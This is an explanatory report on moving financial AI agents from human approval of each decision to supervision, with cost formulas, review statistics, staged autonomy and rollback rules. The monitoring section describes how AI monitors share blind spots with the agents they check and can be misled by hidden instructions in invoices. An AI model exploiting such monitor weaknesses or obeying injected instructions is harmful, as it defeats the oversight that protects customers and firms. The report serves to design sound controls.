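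### AI systems that monitor other AI

An AI monitor can read every action at any hour, instead of only a sample. The Financial Stability Board expects such monitoring to become warranted as firms use AI for more tasks, and accepts that it may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with a similar approach called "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another's performance, according to a toolkit that their international association, IOSCO, finalised in May 2026.

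A monitor can help staff find more errors while reading fewer cases than they would in a random sample, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 20 wrong. A monitor checks them all, detects 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions. Staff then read 16 real errors and about 100 false alarms, so roughly one in seven cases contains an error. A 2% random sample would give them 200 cases to read, with an average of 0.4 errors among them.

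The monitor is also much faster. It may stop the first error if it can hold a payment while it checks, whereas random sampling lets dozens through.

But the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both misread a type of invoice in the same way, the monitor will approve those mistakes even if it reads all 10,000 actions.

There is good evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

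Shashwat Goel and colleagues tested AI judges more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' capabilities. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable.

Both studies used general tests, not bank payments or insurance claims, and AI has improved a great deal since, so they don't show how many errors a monitor in a bank would miss. They are still a strong reason not to multiply two error rates together. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and a monitor misses 10% of errors on average, multiplying suggests that 0.1% of actions will be undetected errors. That figure is correct only if the monitor also misses 10% of this agent's errors, which a bank has to measure by testing the monitor on them.

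Giving the monitor different evidence may help more than buying it from a different company. The Financial Stability Board similarly considers benchmarking most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods. A monitor that reads only the claims agent's summary can't find a fact the summary left out, but one that checks the plumber's bank details against last year's payments might find a fraud the agent missed.

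Giving the monitor different evidence from the agent also protects against manipulation. A hidden instruction in an invoice could mislead both the agent and a monitor that reads the same invoice, but it can't affect a simple program that compares the amount paid with the amount the insurer's repair network agreed to.

People then need to read the monitor's alerts and also sample the actions it has passed. With the same 2% sample and 60% catch rate as before, they will find a shared blind spot after about 83 errors on average. If they read only the alerts, they won't find it until a customer complains or someone notices that money is missing.

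## What does each design cost?

An approval gate adds reviewer time and delays the customer on every case, including those the AI got right. Supervision costs less when the AI is working normally, but the firm pays for errors that take effect before anyone stops them. To choose between the two, the firm has to work out when the errors a reviewer prevents would cost more than the review.

### When a review pays for itself

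For a proposed payment, let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and *L* the loss from an error. On average, the review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*.

The reviewer's time costs *c*, and the delay costs *w*. The reviewer may also overturn a correct decision. The AI is right with probability 1 − *p*, the reviewer wrongly overrides a share *f* of those correct decisions, and each wrong override costs *K*. The review therefore pays for itself when:

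*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

In an invented example, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, so 1.2% of reviews catch an error. A 12-minute review at €40 an hour costs €8, and delay costs nothing. Reviewers also overturn 1% of correct decisions at a cost of €200 each, which adds an average of €1.96 per review, for a total of €9.96. The break-even loss per error is therefore about €830 (€9.96 ÷ 1.2%), and review costs more than it saves if errors cost less than that. At a catch rate of 20%, the break-even loss rises to about €2,490.

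Faster reviews lower the break-even loss only if reviewers still catch the errors. Cutting the review to three minutes would lower it to €330 if the catch rate stayed the same. If the catch rate fell to 20%, the break-even loss would be €990, higher than with the slower review.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review pays when the software's error probability exceeds the error rate left after review by more than the cost of review divided by the loss. In the example, 0.8% of payments would still be wrong after review, so this rule gives a break-even loss of about €667. The other €163 comes from wrong overrides. Lonkar notes that a firm using the rule has to add queueing delay and errors made in review.

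The formula can also show how much a review is worth. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the highest review cost at which sending unclear cases to people is still worthwhile. In the example, if an error would cost €1,000, the insurer can spend up to €10.04 on time and delay, enough for about 15 minutes of a handler's work.

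Firms' ordinary records often won't include *d* and *f*. Lonkar recommends separately recording the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they change and the cases they pass on because nobody can settle them. Reviewers can't report errors they didn't notice, so somebody has to recheck a sample of approved cases to find them.

### Whose loss counts

*L* is the hardest number to choose, because a wrongful refusal saves the insurer money. An insurer that counted only its own losses would never pay a handler to review the refusal of a €3,000 claim. To protect the customer, the insurer has to include in *L* the €3,000 the customer loses and any further harm.

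Legal duties can also require a review that costs more than it saves. A Californian health insurer must have a clinician decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary, however small the bill. A European bank that owes a refused applicant a human review must provide it even if the credit card would have earned the bank less than €8.

### Pricing the 1,000 actions

The household insurer's agent from the earlier example proposes 1,000 actions a day. Reviewing all of them for 12 minutes each would take 200 staff hours and cost €8,000. Reviewing only the 200 that the routing rules escalate would take 40 hours and cost €1,600.

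That saves €6,400 a day in reviewers' time but lets more errors through. The table uses the same rates as before, with an assumed average cost per error of €2,000 among the 200 escalated actions and €300 among the other 800. For simplicity, the 800 include the few actions that the engine blocks. These numbers are invented too.

| Cost per day | No review | Review of 200 actions | Review of all 1,000 |
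|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | €0 | €1,600 | €8,000 |
| Wrong overrides | €0 | €392 | €1,960 |
| Errors that get through | €12,800 | €8,000 | €5,120 |
| Total | €12,800 | €9,992 | €15,080 |

Reviewing everything lets the fewest errors through, but it costs more in total than reviewing nothing. Each review of a small action costs €9.96 and prevents an average loss of only €3.60.

The design in the middle column depends on its rules escalating the right cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which uses an environmental case study, shows that an organisation with limited review capacity should start with the cases where it expects to save most. Each extra review then saves no more than the one before. The paper also shows that reviewers improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the model on the cases they receive. An insurer should check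 whether its own reviewers outperform the model on escalated cases, because people may do worst on the difficult ones.

A simulation of US food benefits suggests that AI can make review cheaper by pointing people to likely errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared ordinary checks of risky categories with a combination of those checks and checks of items that an AI had flagged. Using ordinary checks alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much as the combination when ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, and 2.5 times as much when they succeeded 90% of the time. The ordinary checks were still useful because they could correct errors the AI could not detect.

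### How queues add delay

The example set the cost of delay at zero, but a case usually has to wait before anyone opens it. In a simple model of a queue with one reviewer, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is the average review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If reviews average 12 minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, cases are decided an hour after they arrive, on average. If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the average rises to four hours.

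In the model, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. When several arrive together, a reviewer with little free time takes a long while to catch up.

Cutting staff hours can therefore save too little money to justify the added delay. If handlers each have their own queue and are busy 80% of the time, 40 hours of reviews require 50 paid hours, or €2,000 a day. If they are busy 95% of the time, the same reviews require about 42 paid hours, or €1,684. The insurer saves €316, but each of the 200 cases takes three hours longer on average. This adds 600 hours of waiting in total, so the insurer saves about 53 cents for each extra hour.

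Sharing one queue greatly shortens waits. If 25 cases an hour go to six handlers who each take the next case when they are free, the handlers are busy 83% of the time, but the average wait before a review starts is only about seven minutes. Waits stay short only while the handlers can keep up. If a storm brings 36 cases an hour, the backlog grows by six cases every hour. Opening hours also matter, since a case that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

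An instant euro payment normally arrives in under ten seconds. A 2022 European Commission assessment reported that screening for people under sanctions raised alerts on 0.4% to 9.4% of cross-border instant payments, and that up to 99.8% of those alerts were false. Banks couldn't check the alerts in time, so they rejected the payments or sent them as ordinary transfers. If each check cost €8, an illustrative figure, a bank with a 99.8% false-alert rate would spend about €4,000 for each genuine match.

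In 2024, the European Union changed how banks screen instant euro payments. Banks must now check at least daily whether their customers are subject to an EU asset freeze or similar financial restriction, instead of screening each payment for this. An employee can then examine a possible match without a ten-second deadline. Under a separate EU rule, payment firms report data that will let the Commission assess whether the share of rejected payments has changed.

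### What it costs to review alerts

Money-laundering alerts also create a lot of work for little result. According to Hong Kong's banking regulator, many banks there that use AI monitoring said they adopted it mainly because of the volume of false alerts (HKMA, 2024). *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that more than 95% of alerts are false, but the share varies widely between systems, so a bank should measure its own.

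The cost of investigating an alert depends heavily on which work is counted. FinCEN (2020), the US agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions, estimated the burden on banks. The law firm Sidley (2020) summarises the estimate as 5.56 million cases taking about 1.8 million hours and costing $90.8 million. That is about 20 minutes and $16 a case. The estimate covers only alerts that banks had already turned into cases, so it leaves out the initial review of alerts they dismissed.

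*Joint Trades to FinCEN*, from the US securities industry group SIFMA, cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks spent 21.41 hours for every report they filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. The trade groups argue that FinCEN leaves out steps that a bank can't skip. They want lighter reporting duties, so they have an interest in a high figure.

US firms filed more than 4.1 million reports in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters. That is about 8 million hours of work at FinCEN's rate and about 88 million at the banks' rate. Because these estimates differ so much, a bank that wants to know what AI would save has to time its own investigations first.

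Better AI can increase reviewers' workload. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system for finding money mules. Three full-time analysts handled its alerts for a month. The share of useful alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, but the number of alerts per month also rose, from 211 to 302.

False alerts fell from about 82 to 33, while useful ones rose from about 129 to 269. The bank probably caught more money mules, but its analysts have 43% more work if each alert takes as long as before. One month of results can't show whether the improvement will last.

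Growth in payments also increases reviewers' workload. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) reports that payments through Hong Kong's fast payment system more than tripled in four years. A bank whose payments grew at that rate would need more than three times as many reviewers if nothing else changed.

Marketing-Interactive's *HKMA highlights positive GenAI findings for banks* describes early tests in which generative AI cut the time needed to prepare a suspicious transaction report by 30% to 80%. The time saving on a whole case is smaller if the analyst still has to investigate the customer's payments.

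### Handling times and automation at insurers and lenders

Published handling times often cover only the AI's work, although the customer may still be waiting when it finishes. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international insurer whose underwriters used to take one to three days to prepare a preliminary assessment of a client. AI now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review the draft. The insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month. If each review took 12 minutes, the team would spend 800 hours a month on reviews, roughly the work of five full-time employees.

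Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports that handling a pet insurance claim cost the company $44 in 2021 and $14 in 2025. From the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2025, Lemonade added 1.2 million customers while its headcount fell by 6%. The company credits AI and automation, although spreading fixed costs over more claims may also have helped.

Even a 12-minute review, at the hypothetical wage, would add more than half to the $14 cost per claim. This helps explain why an insurer with many small claims would rather supervise payments than approve each one.

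The Chinese insurer Ping An reports some of the highest rates of automation. According to its *Technology*, the company settled 70% of personal injury claims automatically in 2025, in as little as 51 seconds. It underwrote 94% of life insurance policies within seconds. The 51 seconds is a best case, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical claimant waits.

Ping An also reports that detecting fraud saved 10.51 billion yuan in claims in 2025. Refusing an honest claim that the software mistakes for fraud also reduces what the insurer pays, so a firm should subtract any wrongful refusals from a saving like this.

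Upstart (2026), a US company whose AI assesses borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that it fully automates over 90% of loans, "with no human intervention by Upstart", though the banks' own staff may still work on them. In its review of 2025, Upstart reports that lending through its platform grew by 86% while its headcount grew by 18%, so lending per employee rose by about 58%. That would have been difficult if staff had approved each loan by hand, but the figures don't measure how the loans will perform.

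### The full cost of supervision

The earlier table covers only the cost of errors that get through. A firm also has to pay people to watch the system, keep its logs, correct mistakes and deal with angry customers. The next table adds these costs for the design in which handlers approve 200 actions, using more invented numbers and assuming 250 working days a year.

| Extra cost of supervising the rest | Assumption | Cost per day |
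|---|---|---|
| Checking the 80 flagged actions | 12 minutes each | €640 |
| Monitoring, logs and an engineer on call | €150,000 a year | €600 |
| Correcting errors | 16 a day, 30 minutes each | €320 |
| Compensation | Two customers a day, €100 each | €200 |
| A rare large fault | €1 million once in ten years | €400 |
| Total | | €2,160 |

This brings the cost of the layered design to €12,152 a day, compared with €15,080 for approving everything. The insurer saves €6,400 in reviewers' time but only about €2,900 overall. The true saving is probably somewhat larger, because an insurer that approves everything must also keep logs and correct the errors its handlers miss.

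*Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time AI saves with the time people later spend correcting its mistakes. The same comparison can be applied to dropping a review. In the example, 100 reviews take 1,200 minutes and catch 1.2 errors, or one error for every 1,000 minutes. Dropping the reviews therefore saves staff time unless an error takes more than about 17 hours to correct. Few overpayments take that long, so the case for requiring approval depends mostly on preventing lost money and harm to customers.

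Checking an action after it takes effect is also worth less than checking it before, because the money has already gone. If the insurer can recover only half the loss, the break-even loss for a later check doubles from €830 to €1,660. But a later check keeps nobody waiting, and it can also reveal a fault that affects other payments, a benefit the formula leaves out.

Monitoring costs continue after launch because error rates change. *Counting the Bandages* also tested AI reviewers on AI-written drafts. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, a reviewer checked less and let more mistakes through. A bank that gives its AI monitor last year's error rate could have the same problem if an update raises the rate. The Financial Stability Board warns that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems.

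Compensation can be as large as the payment. Under the European Union's 2024 rules, a bank must check whether the payee's name matches the account before the customer authorises a euro transfer. If the bank gets this check wrong and the money therefore goes to the wrong person, the bank must refund the full amount without delay. For a €20,000 transfer, *L* is at least €20,000 unless the bank can get the money back.

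The cost of rare, large faults is the hardest to estimate. If one happens every ten years, it adds €400 a day to the cost in the example. If one happened every year, it would add €4,000 a day, and having handlers approve every decision would become the cheaper design, provided they could have prevented the fault. Two years of good results aren't enough to tell which frequency is right. No one could have predicted the size of Knight Capital's 2012 loss from its ordinary trading days.

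A firm has more control over the size of such a loss than over how often it occurs. If a daily payment ceiling and a tested way to stop the agent limited the worst loss to €200,000, even one such loss a year would cost an average of €800 a day, and the layered design would still be cheaper than approving everything.

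## When can a firm move from approving decisions to supervising them?

Even if supervising an AI system would cost less than approving its decisions, a firm needs evidence that the change is safe. That evidence must cover the staff as well as the AI's error rate, because a clean record proves little if the reviewers weren't paying attention. Cao (2026) similarly argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that an agent's capabilities are only part of the decision, and that banks must also settle who can intervene.

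### The usual stages

An AI system usually gains authority in stages. The table shows how an insurer might do this for burst-pipe claims.

| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides last year's claims again | It reaches the right result, and staff can explain each serious disagreement |
| Shadow running | Decides new claims alongside handlers, with no effect | The results hold up on live claims, including in winter |
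| Proposal | Proposes payments that wait for a handler | Errors are rare, and the insurer has measured the handlers' catch rate |
| Small limits | Pays up to £300 without approval | Random checks find few errors, and staff have practised stopping it |
| Wider limits | Pays up to £1,000, and later £2,000 | The same evidence again, at each new limit |

Life insurers often use replay before they launch a new way of assessing applicants. Risk Management's *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting* (2019) describes how they run applications that underwriters have already decided through the new rules. The underwriters may have made mistakes, so an AI that reproduces all their decisions isn't necessarily right.

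Shadow running can also reveal problems in the process around the AI. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, lists missing data, unnecessary escalations and unnoticed corrections by employees. For example, handlers may have been fixing wrong policy numbers for years. The guide includes autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, so an insurer's agent following it could only propose payments. That limit is sensible for a small company, but an insurer with payment ceilings and a claims department can reasonably go further.

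Each type of decision needs its own evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents, gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. Raising a level requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation. Under that rule, a good record on burst-pipe claims wouldn't allow the agent to pay storm claims.

These frameworks are proposals, and in some fields, researchers have barely begun to test them. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) sets out similar stages for agents that interpret satellite images after disasters, and notes that nobody had published a replay or shadow study of such an agent.

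### How much a clean record proves

Suppose handlers review 1,000 of the AI's proposals and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and its decisions are independent, the chance of *n* decisions with no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

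The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The statistician Hanley described this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

If reviewers find no errors in 1,000 decisions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.3%, assuming they catch every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the bound rises to 3/(0.6 × 1,000), or 0.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives advice on medical research, similarly recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero.

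To rule out a serious error rate above one in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 decisions in which reviewers find no serious error, assuming they catch every one, or 50,000 if they catch 60%. The household insurer in the earlier example reviews 90 proposed refusals a day, so 50,000 would take more than two years of working days, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. So for rare but serious errors, the insurer can't rely on a clean record and has to limit the damage or keep requiring approval.

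Some published thresholds are much lower. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes stages for agents that release software, and the last promotion requires a 95% success rate and no policy violations in 100 releases. A clean record of 100 is compatible with a violation rate as high as 3%, by the rule of three. That rate may be acceptable for software that engineers can restore in minutes, but not for letters refusing claims.

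A firm also has to choose *n* before it starts counting. If it restarts the count after every error until it gets 1,000 error-free decisions in a row, even a poor system will eventually pass. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would need about 30,000 decisions on average, or a month at 1,000 a day. It is better to keep the errors in the count and use a higher bound, which is about 4.7/*n* with one error in *n* decisions and about 6.3/*n* with two.

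An insurer that put the upper bound of 0.3% into the break-even formula as the expected error rate would probably overestimate what review is worth, because the bound isn't the most likely rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. They recommend including whatever else is known in the estimate, such as the error rates of similar systems.

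### When the record stops applying

The calculation assumes that future decisions will resemble past ones. A thousand burst-pipe claims from one cold week are also weaker evidence than a thousand spread over a year, because they may all involve the same few situations.

A new model version most directly weakens the inference from a clean record, because that record belongs to the old version. The new version may be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports advice from Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers. He recommends reassessing controls whenever a company updates a model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or gives an agent a broader mandate, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. An insurer might rerun a set of test claims after rewording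 a prompt, but return to shadow running after replacing the model. The insurer won't know to run these checks if its supplier changes the model without telling it, so the contract should require notice.

The customers can change too, even if the software doesn't. US life insurers have experience of this.

### How US life insurers loosened their checks

Since 2012, US life insurers have let some applicants skip the usual blood tests and medical exams, a practice called accelerated underwriting. Many insurers use automated rules and predictive models to help decide who qualifies, but a human underwriter still takes part in most of these decisions. Because insurers removed medical evidence more often than they removed people, accelerated underwriting is only a partial example of moving from approval to supervision, though it does show how firms reduce checks in practice.

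*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) describes two ways insurers monitor the results of letting applicants skip tests. In a random holdout, the insurer randomly selects some applicants who would have skipped the tests and usually puts them through the traditional process before making an offer. In a post-issue audit, it reviews medical records after the decision. Seeman and Herzog, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re, advise checking a high share of cases at first, sometimes 100% in a pilot, and reducing it once the insurer is comfortable with the results.

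A 2018 survey in Munich Re's *The New Paradigm for Risk Selection* found that insurers commonly held out 10% of cases at launch, then raised or lowered the share. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), 59% of insurers used random holdouts. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year, because a percentage alone may give a small insurer too few cases to learn from.

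Seeman and Herzog analysed more than 33,000 checked cases from 30 programmes. In 81% of them, the check put the applicant in the same risk class as the accelerated decision. In the rest, the errors ranged from small differences in price to accepting people the insurer should have declined. Seeman and Herzog estimated that these errors would raise the cost of death claims by 12% to 15% compared with full underwriting. These figures are projections, because too few customers have died to measure the effect directly.

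The estimated extra cost rose over time in more programmes than it fell. Seeman and Herzog suggest that growing awareness of the route without blood tests may have attracted more applicants who misreported their health. In the data, 40% of tobacco users hadn't disclosed their tobacco use. A claims agent could face the same problem once dishonest claimants learn which claims it pays without human review.

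Insurers widened their limits in response to competition as well as evidence. The typical maximum policy for accelerated underwriting was $1 million in 2018. By autumn 2024 the average maximum was $2.5 million, according to Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*. Some insurers had raised their limits during the pandemic. Observers expected these increases to be temporary, but the insurers kept them, and competitors raised their own limits to keep up. About a third of programmes took a more cautious approach and varied the limit by age, most often setting it lower for applicants aged 50 or over.

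Insurers have also responded to bad results in ways other than restoring checks. The steps reported to Gen Re include changing models and rules, adding medical claims data and raising prices. Raising prices protects the insurer from the errors without correcting them, and honest applicants help to pay the difference.

### What a low override rate can mean

A firm deciding whether to stop requiring human approval of AI decisions will probably look first at how often its reviewers override the AI. A low rate could mean that the AI makes good decisions or that the reviewers are inattentive, as these two invented teams show.

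| In 1,000 decisions | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 10 | 90 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 81 |

Both teams have an override rate of 0.9%. If the insurer relied on that rate, it would give both agents more authority, even though one makes nine times as many errors as the other. The overrides could also be mistakes, which would make the problem worse.

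### Testing whether reviewers are paying attention

The most direct test is to plant errors. The insurer adds claims with known mistakes to the queue and counts how many the handlers catch, while the payment system blocks any they approve. In airport security, software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

If handlers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 75%. Planting errors too often would make handlers more alert than usual, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. At one planted error per 100 cases, a team that reviews 200 cases a day needs 25 days to see 50. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones and include wrongful refusals. Otherwise, the test may only measure how well handlers catch obvious errors.

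Planted errors can also serve as training. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that people who encounter system errors in training get better at identifying them later. This finding doesn't establish how well the share of planted errors people catch predicts the share of real errors they will catch.

In a blind second review, another handler decides the same claim without seeing the AI's answer or the first handler's decision. A senior colleague then settles any disagreement. If the two reviews are independent, the firm can also estimate how many errors both handlers missed. Suppose the first handler finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The first handler found 18 of the 24 errors the second found, or 75%, so the total is probably about 30/0.75 = 40. Together they found 36, so they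 missed about four. If both tend to overlook the same kind of error, the estimate is too low.

The life insurers' checks are the closest large-scale evidence on second reviews, and they show why a high rate of agreement can mislead. In Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, the results of random holdouts matched the accelerated decision 77% of the time, and those of post-issue audits matched it 86% of the time. But the audits found more of the severe errors, because medical records revealed illnesses and substance use that applicants hadn't mentioned. Holdouts were better at finding smokers because they used laboratory tests. A second claims handler therefore also needs evidence that the first didn't have.

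Holdouts can also miss the applicants who are most important to check. On average, about 10% of applicants selected for a holdout withdrew, and some of them may have had something to hide.

The third test is to have handlers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Sterz and colleagues report that people who have to think about a case first seem to be somewhat less swayed by the AI's answer, though they like such systems less. To measure this effect, an insurer could randomly choose which files show the AI's answer first. If handlers agree with the AI on 98% of those files but on only 90% of the others, the AI's answer is probably changing their decision in about eight cases in 100. A senior handler can then check a sample of the disagreements to find out whether the AI or the handlers were right. When handlers decide first, each file takes as long as it would without AI, so most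 firms would do this only for a sample.

### What a claims supervisor needs

A handler who is good at approving claims won't necessarily be good at supervising an AI system that approves them. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the supervisor can change the outcome. A claims supervisor should be able to remove a payment from the evening list and suspend the agent. A stop button that only sends the IT department a request, which it reads days later, is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

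Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a response. The supervisor needs the invoice, the photographs and the policy as well as the AI's summary, and should know what normal claims look like. They also need to know the consequences of stopping the agent, such as a family being left without a plumber.

Someone has self-control if they can decide what to do and carry it out. A supervisor near the end of a 12-hour shift may have the controls and documents they need but lack self-control because they can no longer concentrate. The same can happen to a rested supervisor if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

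A supervisor has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to customers' interests. A supervisor whose bonus depends on how quickly the team pays claims has a reason not to stop any payments, and one whose bonus depends on how little the insurer pays has a reason to ignore wrongful refusals.

Supervisors may pay closer attention if they have to explain their decisions, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may leave wrong outputs uncorrected. An insurer could reduce this problem by also asking supervisors to explain a random sample of the payments they let through.

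In Sterz and colleagues' account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. A supervisor who had no way to see an invoice therefore isn't morally responsible for paying it, even if the log contains their name. Firms can use these conditions to spot, before anything goes wrong, where a supervisor would face the unfair blame that Elish described. However, the conditions come from reasoning about what oversight is for, so they don't show how much each one would raise a supervisor's catch rate. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how effective oversight must be.

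### Keeping staff able to take over

Supervision can safely replace approval only if people can still do the work when the AI fails. Mitchell and colleagues want firms to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep them skilled at the work.

At an insurer, claims handlers could supervise the AI for part of the day and settle claims for the rest. Each could decide a few claims a week from start to finish without AI. This would keep them in practice, and comparing their decisions with the AI's would provide the test of independent judgement described above.

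To restore approval, a firm needs enough skilled people to review the decisions. At the household insurer in the earlier example, 780 actions a day go ahead without approval. Reviewing each for 12 minutes would take 156 hours a day, the work of about 20 handlers on eight-hour shifts. The insurer is unlikely to have 20 spare handlers, and it can't train them in a week. It needs a plan for restoring approval in part, such as lowering the payment limit from £2,000 to £500 so that the agent continues to handle only the smallest repairs without approval.

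A stop drill tests the other half of the takeover, which is stopping the agent and handing its work to people. A manager tells the supervisor that the agent has started paying invoices twice. The supervisor withdraws the agent's access to a test copy of the payment system, lists the unfinished claims and passes them to handlers, while someone times each step. If the drill takes two hours, the insurer can work out how much the agent could pay in that time and set the agent's payment ceiling accordingly. Some drills should take place at weekends, when the person who knows the password may be away.

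### When to bring approval back

Taking authority away from an AI system should be easier than giving it more. In *The Digital Apprentice*, a person must authorise a promotion, but the agent loses a level automatically when its quality falls. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, has a similar rule for cases such as a model upgrade that makes results worse. This makes sense in finance because returning to approval unnecessarily takes some staff time and delays decisions, while returning too late lets errors continue.

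An insurer might agree on these responses before it removes the gate:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious error, such as a wrongful refusal that leaves a family without heating | Require approval for that type of action until staff find the cause |
| Six or more errors in a weekly sample of 500 payments | Require approval for those payments |
| A new model version | Return to shadow running |
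| A sudden rise in claims of one type | Lower the payment limit and check a larger sample |
| A failed stop drill | Require approval until a drill succeeds |
| Reviewers miss most planted errors | Stop widening limits, and change the reviewers' workload or training |

The threshold of six errors is based on reviewers normally finding errors in 0.5% of payments, or 2.5 in a sample of 500. Chance alone would produce six or more about 4% of the time, which means roughly two false alarms a year. The insurer can accept that if each one brings back approval for only a few days. A threshold of four would cause a false alarm about every four weeks, and managers would soon ignore the alarms.

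Changes in customers' behaviour can be a sign of errors before anyone confirms one. The reinsurer SCOR advises life insurers to watch for a jump in applications through the accelerated route and for many withdrawals among applicants picked for holdouts. A claims department could similarly watch for claimants who drop a claim as soon as someone asks for the original receipt.

Restoring approval won't help much if the reviewers miss most errors, so the last row of the table gives a different response. Team B would also miss 90% of the errors at an approval gate. The insurer would have to give the team fewer cases, better evidence or a second reviewer before its approval offered much protection.

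Once engineers fix a fault, the agent is in effect a new version. The insurer can replay the claims that went wrong to check the repair, but it needs a new count of error-free decisions before it removes the human approval step again.
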